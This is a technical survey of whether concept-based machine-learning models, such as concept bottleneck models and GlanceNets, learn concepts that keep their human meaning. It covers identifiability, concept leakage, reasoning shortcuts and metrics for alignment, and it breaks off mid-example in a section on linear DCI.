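# Whether learned concepts can be guaranteed to keep their human meaning

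## What a guarantee of meaning would have to show

A concept-based model is a machine-learning system that works in two steps. A neural network, the concept extractor, first describes an input in terms that people have names for, such as "red light" or "pedestrian". An inference layer then computes the answer from that description. People can read the description, compare it with the input and correct any errors, which they cannot do with an ordinary network. In some models the inference layer is learned along with the rest, often as a simple weighted sum. In others, called neuro-symbolic predictors, the inference layer is a logical rule that people write beforehand.

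The two-step design depends on the names. Anyone who reads "red light" in the description assumes that the network has found a red light, but nothing in the design ensures that it has. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to prove that, under stated conditions, what a network learns under a name is what people mean by it.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of how neuro-symbolic models go wrong, uses a simplified driving task throughout that shows the difficulty. The input is a dashcam image, and the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian; otherwise it may go. Suppose that for one image the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. If the model treats the two as independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets a probability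 of 0.92. Training adjusts the extractor until these probabilities fit the correct actions. Images are usually not labeled for pedestrians, because annotation is expensive, so the extractor must learn both concepts from the actions alone.

An extractor could have a "red light" unit that fires for both red lights and pedestrians, and a "pedestrian" unit that never fires. If there is a red light or someone is crossing, the "red light" unit fires and the car stops. Otherwise neither unit fires and the car goes. The car's decisions are therefore correct on any number of training images, even if the images cover every combination of lights and people.

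The fault appears when someone uses the concepts for another purpose. If the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will cite a red light that is not there. If an ambulance used the same concepts with a rule that it may pass a red light in an emergency when nobody is on the road, it would drive towards the pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues call such a case a reasoning shortcut, in which a model gives the best possible answers using the wrong concepts.

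### Factors, human concepts and learned concepts

Explaining exactly what is wrong with the faulty extractor requires separating three descriptions of the same scene. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes one world with two observers, a person and a model. The generative factors, G, are the properties of the world that produce the input X. The person looks at X and describes it in a vocabulary of human concepts, H. The model computes its learned concepts, C, from the same X. Both observers have access to G only through X. The inference layer, β, takes C and returns the answer.

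The concept map, α, connects the factors to the learned concepts. One setting g of the factors can give rise to many inputs: a pedestrian and no red light, by day, in rain, with the person in one coat or another. Run the extractor f on all of them and average its outputs:

α(g) = average of f(X) over all inputs X with G = g

The pair g = (red light, pedestrian) uses 1 for present and 0 for absent. The intended extractor has α(g) = g for all four pairs. The faulty one maps (0,0) to itself and the other three pairs to (1,0). The rule β produces the same action from both extractors' outputs in all four cases.

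The map α can also be stochastic. If the extractor outputs "red light" for 70 per cent of pedestrian scenes and "pedestrian" for the rest, then α(0,1) is a probability distribution with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Because α averages over images, it can be the same for an extractor that gives 70/30 odds on every pedestrian scene and one that is certain about each scene but decides by the colour of the pedestrian's coat.

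One can build the same kind of map from H to C, and this is the one that matters to someone reading the model's description. Most theorems concern G instead, because G produces the data. G and H can differ. A colour-blind observer cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that helped to cause the image. Most people who buy apples do not understand the biological processes that make them look ripe, and "red", the word most of them would use, does not cause the apple's appearance. Vocabulary also varies between people. Marconato and colleagues noted in 2023 that a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that would be meaningless to a patient but no less true.

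Even a single expert can also have more than one correct way to describe the same system. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes resistance, and resistance and current together fix voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A description with two entries and a description with four are both correct, and which is better depends on its purpose.

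So a proof that C recovers G is a proof about meaning only for people whose H matches G, and that match is an extra assumption. It is left unstated in the theory of the driving task, where G consists of the words in the rule and the usual simplifying assumption is that every image determines their values.

### Four things called a guarantee

Papers in this area use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength.

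A definition of success states which maps α count as keeping the meaning, usually by listing harmless changes. Joshi and colleagues set out three standard lists, which can be illustrated with the circuit's temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. If only reordering and rescaling are harmless, then learned concepts equal to 2T, −R, 0.5I and 3V pass. A looser definition allows a smooth invertible function of each quantity, so R³ may stand in for R. The loosest allows each learned concept to be a different weighted sum of all four quantities, as long as the originals can be worked out from the sums. This keeps all the information, but no unit represents a single quantity. A definition doesn't guarantee that any model meets it, but it determines what a later proof would establish. A proof up to weighted sums is of little use to someone who wants to read the units one by one. Alignment,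 a stricter definition, requires each unit to follow one factor and rise or fall steadily with it.

An identifiability theorem says that unlimited data would determine the concepts up to the harmless changes. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, state the general form. Let θ stand for everything that specifies a model and P_θ for the distribution of data it generates. Then θ is identifiable up to an equivalence ~ if

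P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′

In words, two models that fit unlimited data equally well can differ only in harmless ways. For the driving task, the theorem would be that every extractor that fits the actions perfectly has α(g) = g. The faulty extractor is a counterexample, so no such theorem holds under the stop rule. Where such a theorem does hold, it guarantees that the data contain the information needed to identify the concepts. It doesn't establish how much data is enough or whether training will find the best fit, and it no longer applies if its assumptions are false. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) state in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* that identifiability is a property of the infinite-data limit and that no finite data set achieves it.

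Finite-sample bounds fill part of that gap. Such a bound gives a number of examples that is enough to bring the error below a chosen level ε, except with some small probability δ. Marconato and colleagues restate a bound from Wang and others for a model that sees k handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. If the same network processes each digit separately and the rule meets a certain condition, the sufficient number of examples grows roughly as 1/ε^k. Halving the permitted error in the concepts therefore multiplies that number by about four with two digits and about sixteen with four.

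Bounds of this kind are rare. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) say they know of only one earlier paper with error bounds for causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden factors and the causal relations between them. The error in that earlier paper shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Both papers cover only inputs that are linear functions of the factors.

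It also matters which step a bound covers. Fokkema and colleagues bound the number of labelled examples needed to match a model's learned variables to human concepts. Their theorem assumes that the variables have already recovered the factors perfectly, up to harmless changes, so the finite-sample guarantee covers only the matching, and the recovery before it still relies on identifiability.

The last of the four tests is done on a trained model. It is the only one that examines the network someone means to use, and it needs inputs whose true concepts are known. Accuracy on the final answers is not enough, as we saw in the car example. Researchers commonly compute a score between 0 and 1 that compares known factors with learned concepts, and treat a high value as success. Joshi and colleagues checked these scores on representations they had built by hand, so they knew the correct result in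 advance. The mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each factor with its best-matching unit, reached 0.97 for units that mixed several factors, because the factors were correlated. A popular score for disentanglement (the property that each learned concept depends on at most one factor) was perfect for a representation that had lost nine out of ten factors.

Random units with no relation to the input can still have a mean correlation coefficient of the order of √(2 ln m / n), where m is the number of units and n the number of samples. For a thousand random units and a hundred samples, this is about 0.37. Joshi and colleagues conclude that none of the scores is trustworthy in every setting, even though the factors were known in the cases they considered. In photographs of a street, the factors are not known in advance.

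### Why unlimited data can leave the meaning open

Of the four, identifiability has to be proved first. If two incompatible meanings fit unlimited data equally well, no number of examples will reduce the error. The usual obstacle is a symmetry, and the simplest one requires only two factors.

Let G₁ be the size of a shape and G₂ its brightness, and let each follow a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1), independently of the other. Plotted against each other, the pairs form a round cloud, because their joint density depends only on G₁² + G₂², the squared distance from the centre. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

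C₁ = (G₁ + G₂)/√2  and  C₂ = (G₂ − G₁)/√2

A round cloud looks the same after a rotation, so C₁ and C₂ are still independent and still follow standard bell curves. A program that undoes the rotation and then draws the shape produces the same images, with the same frequencies, as the original process. But C₁ and C₂ each depend on both size and brightness, so neither has the meaning of the original units. When size and brightness are both 1, C = (1.41, 0). If size rises to 2 and brightness stays at 1, C becomes (2.12, −0.71), so both units move by 0.71. An equal change in brightness would also move both by 0.71. Nothing in the images favours (G₁, G₂) over (C₁, C₂).

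Xi and Bloem-Reddy turned this into a general theorem about models that generate inputs from hidden factors. Such a model has a set of permitted distributions for the factors and a set of permitted functions from factors to inputs. A change of the factors goes undetected exactly when it turns one permitted distribution into another and is equivalent to applying one permitted function and then the inverse of another. Any assumption that shrinks either set can remove ambiguities.

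If the functions are linear, for example, replacing the bell curve with another distribution leaves only the order and scale of the factors undetermined. Two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees produces a diamond, which is a visibly different distribution.

That remedy fails with flexible functions, and neural networks are very flexible. One can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. The result fills the same square evenly, but each new coordinate depends on both old ones. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many such scramblings, each of which mixes every factor into every coordinate and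 leaves the distribution unchanged. A method given only the inputs cannot distinguish the original factors from the scrambled ones, so whatever it learns is entangled with respect to at least one of the two. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had shown something similar in 1999, but the 2018 paper, presented at a conference in 2019, became the reference point for later machine-learning work.

The theorem is about arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues noted that real data may have structure for a method to exploit, and they tested whether existing methods did so. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets, with six strengths of each method's main setting and 50 random starts at each strength. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those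 models without using the true factors as labels. A follow-up by the same group, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), contrasts unsupervised disentanglement with ordinary supervised learning, where even a crude method that copies the answer of the nearest known examples succeeds given unlimited data.

The car example also has a symmetry, but it is in the rule. Swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" leaves the condition "red light or pedestrian" unchanged, so correct actions are not enough to distinguish the two words.

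### What can be added

Guarantees since then have come from adding information that the symmetry does not respect. There are roughly four sorts.

Structural assumptions restrict how factors may combine and how they may act on the input. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) derives identifiability without labels by assuming that different factors change the input in perpendicular directions and that every combination of factor values is possible. The second assumption is enough to exclude the rotated square, because at the tip of a diamond one coordinate determines the other. The result is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which makes no such restriction. Anyone relying on the result has to believe the assumptions, and unlabelled inputs may not be enough to check them.

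Varied data come from several situations in which the factors behave differently. Suppose that in a second batch of images the variance of size is 4 while that of brightness is still 1. The true factors are independent in both batches, but the rotated pair has a correlation of −0.6 in the second, which shows that it is not the true pair. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) similarly relies on differences between classes of observations, and reports experiments in which these were enough to recover the hidden concepts. Such methods typically recover factors only up to reordering and some change of scale, so someone still has to find out which unit represents size.

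Logical rules tie the concepts to answers that people already have. If a rule gave a different answer for every combination of concepts, any swap would produce wrong answers. But the stop rule has only two answers for four combinations, and few useful rules come much closer to one answer per combination. How much a rule helps therefore depends on its details and on limits placed on the extractor.

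Concept labels are the most direct addition. Someone marks whether each training image contains a red light, and the unit has to match those labels. Labeling costs money, and a unit that matches the labels on the training images may still not have the human meaning. Fokkema and colleagues imagine a model that learns "cow" from pictures taken in Switzerland and comes to associate the word with mountains. This is concept leakage, in which a unit carries information that does not belong to the concept it is named for, and it can occur even when every concept has labels.

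## Concept labels: the concept bottleneck model

Labels have an advantage over the other kinds of added information because they come from people. A radiologist who marks "bone spur" on an X-ray supplies a value of H directly, so nobody has to assume that H matches G. If a network then marks new X-rays as she would, it seems to have learned what she means by "bone spur".

### Two stages and three ways to train them

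*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the current form of this approach. Since at least 2009, programs for recognising faces and animals had predicted named attributes first and the answer second. Ordinary neural networks then outperformed them, which gave the impression that naming the intermediate steps reduces accuracy. Koh and colleagues proposed a method that works on any such network. They resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differs from its concept's label. The layers up to that point become the extractor f, and the layers after it become the inference layer β. The answer β(f(X)) then depends on the input only through the learned concepts C = f(X).

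They compared three ways of training the two parts.

- Independent training fits f to the concept labels, and separately fits β to predict answers from the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits f in the same way, but then fits β to predict answers from the outputs of f.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts), where the number λ sets how much the concepts count.

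The knee data consisted of 36,369 X-rays, each with an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 and ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird data consisted of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as "black wings". The bird attributes were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it.

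| Training | Knee grade (root-mean-square error) | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (from a separate readout) |

Adding the bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the knees and lowered accuracy by a few points on the birds, and the units matched their labels well. A person can also intervene by overwriting a concept they see is wrong, and β then recomputes the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the true values, and correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

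Correcting the concept values made one of the knee models slightly worse. That model was trained jointly with λ at only 0.01, and its units matched the true concepts less well. Presumably β had come to rely on other information in those units, which the corrections erased.

### How a unit comes to carry more than its concept

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain the mechanism with an animal classifier that has two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so anyone who knows only that an animal has fur and a tail must guess between them. But the units usually pass on "soft" values, meaning probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose that the extractor gives these:

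- for a cat, fur 0.9 and tail 0.7
- for a dog, fur 0.7 and tail 0.9

Every value rounds to "yes", and every "yes" is correct, so the concept accuracy is perfect. But the inference layer can subtract the tail value from the fur value, which gives +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, so the classifier never makes a mistake.

Joint training rewards this code. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is −ln p, where p is the unit's output. Two outputs of 0.9 give a total penalty of 0.21, while 0.9 and 0.7 give 0.46. But the code cuts the species penalty from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to nearly zero, so it lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 2.8. Outputs of 0.90 and 0.89 add only about 0.01 to the concept penalty, and β can magnify the difference between them with large weights. λ would then have to be about 60 to discourage the code.

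Suppose someone looking at a dog corrects "fur" from 0.7 to its true value of 1. Fur minus tail becomes +0.1, and the answer changes from dog to cat. If she also raises "tail" to 1, the difference is zero and the output favors neither animal.

The concept map α reveals the fault only if G includes the species. Then α sends a furry, tailed cat to (0.9, 0.7) and a furry, tailed dog to (0.7, 0.9), so the "fur" unit depends on something other than fur. If G includes only fur and tail, α averages over furry, tailed cats and dogs. With equal numbers of each, the average is (0.8, 0.8), which hides the fault.

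### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

A bottleneck with a single concept should predict the grade of a knee badly, because one clinical sign gives little information about it. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used this expectation to look for leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They trained knee models on one concept at a time and compared each with an "oracle" that received only the true value of that concept. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained single-concept models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten concepts. So a single unit named after one clinical sign carried most of the information about the grade that the network could extract.

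Independent and sequential training stayed near the oracle, which suggested that keeping the answers away from the extractor would solve the problem. But Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a unit's output. Under both independent and joint training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the maps for "leg colour" missed the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues note that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this use. Still, the majority vote is a reason to expect such maps, because it gives every photograph of a species the same attributes. A network can then recognise the species from any part of the bird and fill in the other attributes.

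In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) then showed that separate training doesn't prevent leakage either. They took images of handwritten digits, half of them even, and removed every 4 and 5. They trained an extractor on the remaining images to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so every label was "no". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using the extractor's two outputs. The true labels would have allowed 50 per cent accuracy, but the second network reached 69 per cent. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that the soft value for "is a 4" reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance varies with the shape of the digit.

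Soft concept values can predict a label well even when the concepts are meaningless. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues made random cuts through the space of images and used the side of each cut an image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, soft values predicted whether a digit was even with 92 per cent accuracy, and rounded values with 78 per cent. So a soft "tremor" unit that predicts Parkinson's disease well is weak evidence that tremor itself predicts the disease.

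Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two of them held. Any two concepts determine the answer only when they agree, which is half the time. The rest is guesswork, so the best possible accuracy from two concepts is 75 per cent. A jointly trained model with units for only two concepts exceeded 90 per cent, and each unit held information about the missing third concept. A spare unit added to capture that concept did not reliably do so.

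Rounding the values to 0 or 1 before β receives them erases the cat–dog code. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used data whose concepts were deliberately uninformative about the answer. Soft models still scored well, while rounded ones fell to near 50 per cent, as they should with such concepts. But the 78 per cent from random cuts suggests that rounding has limits, because enough irrelevant yes-or-no values can together describe an image in some detail. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant concepts leave rounded models open to leakage.

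Rounding also costs accuracy, for which Havasi and colleagues found two causes. One is that the concepts may not contain enough information, which they measure with a completeness score:

completeness = I(Y; H) / I(Y; H, X)

I(Y; H) is the information that the true concepts give about the answer Y, and the denominator is the information that the concepts and the image give together. If the task is to tell cats from dogs and the only concepts are "fur" and "tail", the score is 0. The second cause is that extractors usually predict each concept separately. If a blurred photograph is equally likely to show either fur or scales, separate yes-or-no predictions give "both" a quarter of the time and "neither" another quarter. Havasi and colleagues instead predict the concepts one after another, using the earlier ones to predict each new one, and add a few unnamed units, called a side channel, for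 whatever the listed concepts omit. They report that rounded models with these changes are about as accurate as soft ones, predict concepts much better and improve more when concepts are corrected.

### Penalising what does not belong

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, locate the problem in what training asks for. It asks that one can work out the concept from the unit. It doesn't ask that one can work out nothing else, so a unit that encoded the whole image would satisfy it too. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds the missing demand, which in the present notation is

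I(C_j ; X | H_j) = 0

In words, once the true concept H_j is known, the unit C_j gives no further information about the image. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target of +3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent, and penalise the squared distance between the unit's output and its target. A furry cat and a furry dog therefore have the same target for "fur".

They also add random noise to each unit, which matters as much as the target. Suppose "fur" averages 3.1 for cats and 2.9 for dogs. Without noise, β can tell them apart every time. With noise of standard deviation 1, as in their model, the same difference identifies the animal only about 54 per cent of the time. A useful code therefore needs a wide gap, and the penalty grows with the square of the gap. The targets also help with interventions, because they give "yes" a fixed value of +3. The units in the original bird models had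 no such value, so Koh and colleagues had to use the 95th percentile of each unit's values in training.

If the penalty reached zero, the unit would carry no extra content on the data it covers. In practice, training balances the penalty against the error in the answer. When the concepts are incomplete, some leakage can reduce that error enough to outweigh the penalty, and how much remains depends on the weights given to the two terms.

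Some models represent each concept by a vector of numbers, which leaves more room for other content and can increase leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information the predicted concepts contain about the answer than the true concepts do. In one training run, the excess was 0.052 for the standard bottleneck and 0.098 for a vector model. A third design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A leakage score near zero therefore does not prove that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer.

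### Tests on trained models

Two classifiers could both use the cat–dog code but in opposite directions, with one giving cats the higher "fur" value and the other giving them the higher "tail" value. Each would be perfect on its own. If the outputs of one extractor went to the other's inference layer, every answer would be wrong, whereas two extractors that had learned only the concepts would be interchangeable.

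Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this into a test. On the bird data, with all attributes labelled, they trained five joint models and tried every mismatched pair. Swapping lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average. They then made images of coloured shapes and lowered λ from 1 to 0.01. The models still classified the images almost perfectly, but after a swap their accuracy fell to chance, and so did their agreement with the true concepts.

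As a remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train one extractor together with five inference layers, hide a random fifth of the concepts from each layer, and penalise reliance on unreliable concepts. This roughly doubled accuracy after a swap in the leaky setting. It did not help on the birds, where this measure had shown little problem.

A failed swap is strong evidence of a private code, but a successful swap is weaker evidence that the extractors learned the human concept. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez mention wings that always appear against a blue background. If two extractors both learn to detect blue, they can be swapped even though neither detects wings. Swaps can also succeed on the bird data if every extractor recognises the species first and then fills in the attributes.

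Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, look inside the extractor instead. They group its filters (units in a middle layer that each respond to some visual pattern) by how similarly they behave. Their integrity score is high if the filters in a group follow the same concept and each concept's filters lie mostly in one group. On the birds, a vector model predicted both attributes (91.5 against 90.8 per cent) and species (68.8 against 65.3) more accurately than the standard bottleneck, but had a lower integrity score (0.36 against 0.50). Each figure comes from one training run, and they acknowledge that a high integrity score doesn't show that the filters respond to the right part of the image. In a more direct example, they covered the relevant parts of a hummingbird. The outputs for several of the hidden attributes rose, and the model still named the species correctly.

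### Letting the extra information through

A side channel lets β use unnamed units as well as the concepts, so training has less incentive to encode the extra information in "fur". The risk is that β comes to rely on the unnamed units and the concepts have little effect on its output. Koh and colleagues had already noted that a person can't cleanly correct one concept when a second route to the answer may carry the same information.

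Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this reliance by running a model twice, once normally and once with the side channel set to a value that doesn't depend on the image, so the answer can depend on the image only through the concepts. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two runs agree. With 1,000 independent test images, a finite-sample guarantee puts the measured score within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one with 95 per cent confidence. But the guarantee covers only how often the side channel changes the answer. It assumes that the concepts mean what their names say, and Debot and Marra state in a footnote that ensuring this requires separate measures against leakage.

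They also show that a model may need the side channel even when its list of concepts is complete. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts holds. The concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them computes it, so a simple, readable inference layer can't get the answer from the concepts alone.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, goes further and argues that some leakage is desirable. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", a model without leakage can't recognise reptiles well, and nobody will use it. He calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To achieve this, he proposes also training the model to answer correctly when all concepts are set to their true values. He responds to the complaint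 that users can no longer reconstruct the reasoning by arguing that an incomplete list never fully explains a prediction, with or without leakage.

This is a good argument about usefulness, and the last reply is correct but incomplete. A model without leakage that can't recognise reptiles fails visibly, whereas a leaky model gives the right answer and displays concepts that don't account for it. Espinosa Zarlenga also grants that leakage can badly damage a model's response to corrections when the data change. Even when leakage is benign, the unit contains information that its label doesn't describe, which matters to anyone who wants a guarantee of meaning.

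*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how seeing a model's concepts affects people's decisions, with 705 participants in all. In the first, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, alone or with help from a model that was right on eight of every ten. They scored 76 per cent alone, 81 per cent when they saw the model's answer, and 83 per cent when they also saw its six concepts, whether or not they could change them. The three kinds of help didn't differ significantly overall. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts without being able to change them scored 68 per cent, against 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer.

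In the second study, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively change them. "Striped chest" is easier to check than "time pressure" in an email. So the names are most useful where a person can verify them by looking, and in those cases a unit that responds to something other than its named concept is an obstacle.

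### What complete labels settle

In the best case, every concept has a correct label, data are unlimited, training finds the best fit, and f learns from the concept labels alone. The penalty is then smallest when each unit's output equals the probability of its concept given the image. If the image leaves no doubt about any concept, each probability is 0 or 1, so C equals H and the outputs cannot carry a code. This guarantee needs no assumption about how images are generated.

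The guarantee concerns how whoever supplied the labels uses each concept. To save money, some developers get labels from vision-language models, networks trained on images and text that can judge whether a phrase fits a picture. With unlimited data, C would then equal that model's use of "bone spur", and somebody would still have to show that radiologists use the term in the same way. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez warn that strict training on machine-made labels can copy the labels' errors into the units. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that the method needs concepts that words can specify and a labelling model with knowledge of the field, which specialised tasks often lack. By his reading of the published results, models built this way still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks, so their lists of concepts are incomplete too.

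Even with perfect human labels, a concept unit can carry extra information when an image is ambiguous. Suppose a photograph cuts off an animal's hindquarters, and 99 per cent of the dogs in such pictures have tails but only 95 per cent of the cats do. A perfect extractor outputs 0.99 for the dogs and 0.95 for the cats, so β can use the "tail" unit to distinguish the two species. This happens without any error in training, because the correct probability depends on the species.

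The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond the labelled data. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, such as a forest path, and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models named the wrong species about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for an ordinary network. They did better because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds. But their units still got about 7 per cent of the attributes wrong, roughly eight per bird, compared with 3 per cent on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give even this much protection.

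The labels also do not determine β. The 112 bird attributes allow about 5 × 10³³ combinations, but after the majority vote the labels contain at most 200, one per species, and many different inference layers fit those equally well. A person who corrects one attribute will often create a combination that is not among them, and the model's answer then depends on how training happened to extend β. Koh and colleagues found a related problem with the knee data. They compared two models with similar accuracy on both grades and concepts, one with a weighted sum for β and one with a small network. The same corrections improved the weighted-sum model less, and they could not explain why.

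## GlanceNets: a one-to-one match without noise

Training a bottleneck model rewards each unit for predicting its label, but nothing in the method defines which maps α keep a concept's meaning. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, give such a definition and then design a model to satisfy it. They assume that people understand some of the generative factors G, such as the size of a shape or the colour of someone's hair. These factors stand in for the person's own concepts H, which nobody can observe directly. The named units are aligned with the factors if α has two properties:

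- Disentanglement: each named unit C_j depends on a single factor G_i. As long as G_i stays fixed, no change in the other factors moves C_j.
- Monotonicity: C_j = μ_j(G_i), where the function μ_j either always rises or always falls.

The definition allows no random variation, so two images with the same value of the factor must give the unit the same value, whatever else differs between them. This is hard to achieve with photographs, where a unit for "smiling" will usually shift a little with the lighting. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues extended the definition to maps with random variation.

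### Codes that allow naming and codes that do not

The dSprites data set, which researchers often use to study disentanglement, consists of 737,280 small black-and-white images. Each shows one white shape that varies in kind (square, ellipse or heart), size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Suppose the six sizes are numbered from 1 to 6 and the horizontal positions from 1 to 32, and a model has one unit for each of these two factors.

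A code is still aligned if its units are in the wrong order, or if a unit is rescaled or reversed. If the order is wrong, someone can enlarge the shape, see which unit changes and label it "size". If the unit equals 10 × size, its values run from 10 to 60, and a higher value still means a larger shape. If it equals 7 − size, a higher value means a smaller shape, but anyone who notices this can read it just as well.

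A scrambled code can fail in two ways. If the first unit equals size + position, a value of 5 could mean size 1 at position 4 or size 4 at position 1, so neither name fits and the first property is broken. A code can also be disentangled without being aligned. Suppose the unit depends only on size but assigns the values 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3 to the six sizes in order. It is disentangled and has lost no information, but as the shape grows, the unit drops from 4 to 1 and then jumps to 6. People could memorise six values, but if sizes varied continuously and the code shuffled them in the same way, knowing some of the values would not help anyone predict the rest.

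Two units may follow the same factor, since both can be given its name. A factor without a natural order, such as the kind of shape, needs a separate yes-or-no unit for each option. The definition is stricter than necessary. People could easily understand two units that measured position along the image's diagonals instead of its sides, but the definition excludes them because each mixes horizontal and vertical position. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the stricter definition as a precaution.

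### The model and its training

A GlanceNet is built around a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images with one network, the encoder, and redraw them with another, the decoder. For each unit, the encoder computes a mean and a spread from the image and draws a random value from that distribution. The decoder tries to redraw the image from these values alone. Training rewards accurate redrawing and penalises the encoder if its values stray from a chosen distribution, usually a standard bell curve for each unit. GlanceNets replace this single distribution with one bell-shaped cluster per class and learn each cluster's centre.

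Some of the units have names. The inference layer β receives only these and computes a weighted sum of them for each class, so a reader can see how much each concept added to the answer. The unnamed units go only to the decoder. They can hold whatever it needs to redraw the image, but unlike the side channels in some bottleneck models, they cannot affect the answer.

Training maximises a sum of four terms:

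(fit to the image) + (fit to the answer) − w × (distance from the class's cluster) + γ × (fit to the concept labels)

The numbers w and γ weight the last two terms. Images without concept labels contribute only to the first three. The model compares a unit with its label by rescaling the factor to a number g between 0 and 1 and passing the unit's value through the S-shaped function σ(c) = 1/(1 + e^(−c)). The fit is best when σ(C_j) = g, which means C_j = ln(g/(1 − g)). This expression always increases with g and depends on no other factor, so a unit that fits every label exactly is aligned.

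The other terms give weaker support. A round cluster looks the same after a rotation, so staying close to it cannot by itself favour the right axes. The first three terms also don't rule out the code that let a "fur" unit and a "tail" unit separate cats from dogs. The two species can have clusters with different centres, and the code then improves the fit to the answer without worsening the third term. Only the labels penalise it, as in an ordinary bottleneck model.

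After training, the model uses an open-set check to detect inputs unlike those it has seen. An input passes only if its named and unnamed values lie close enough to the centre of some cluster and the redrawn image is close enough to the original. Marconato and colleagues set each threshold so that 95 per cent of the training images pass, which means that at least 90 per cent pass both. A model trained only on the handwritten digits 4 and 5 would reject a 3 that lands far from both clusters. It would also reject an 8 that lands near one of them, because the decoder has learned to draw only 4s and 5s and will redraw the 8 badly.

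### Measuring alignment with linear DCI

To score alignment, Marconato and colleagues adapted DCI, a measure of disentanglement that Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. They fit a linear formula that predicts the known factors from the units, and then look at how each unit's weights spread over the factors. Suppose that two units and two factors give these weights, ignoring signs:

| | Weight for size | Weight for position |
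|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The spread in a row is its entropy, which is 0 if all the weight falls on one factor and 1 if the weight is equal for all of them. For the first row it is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

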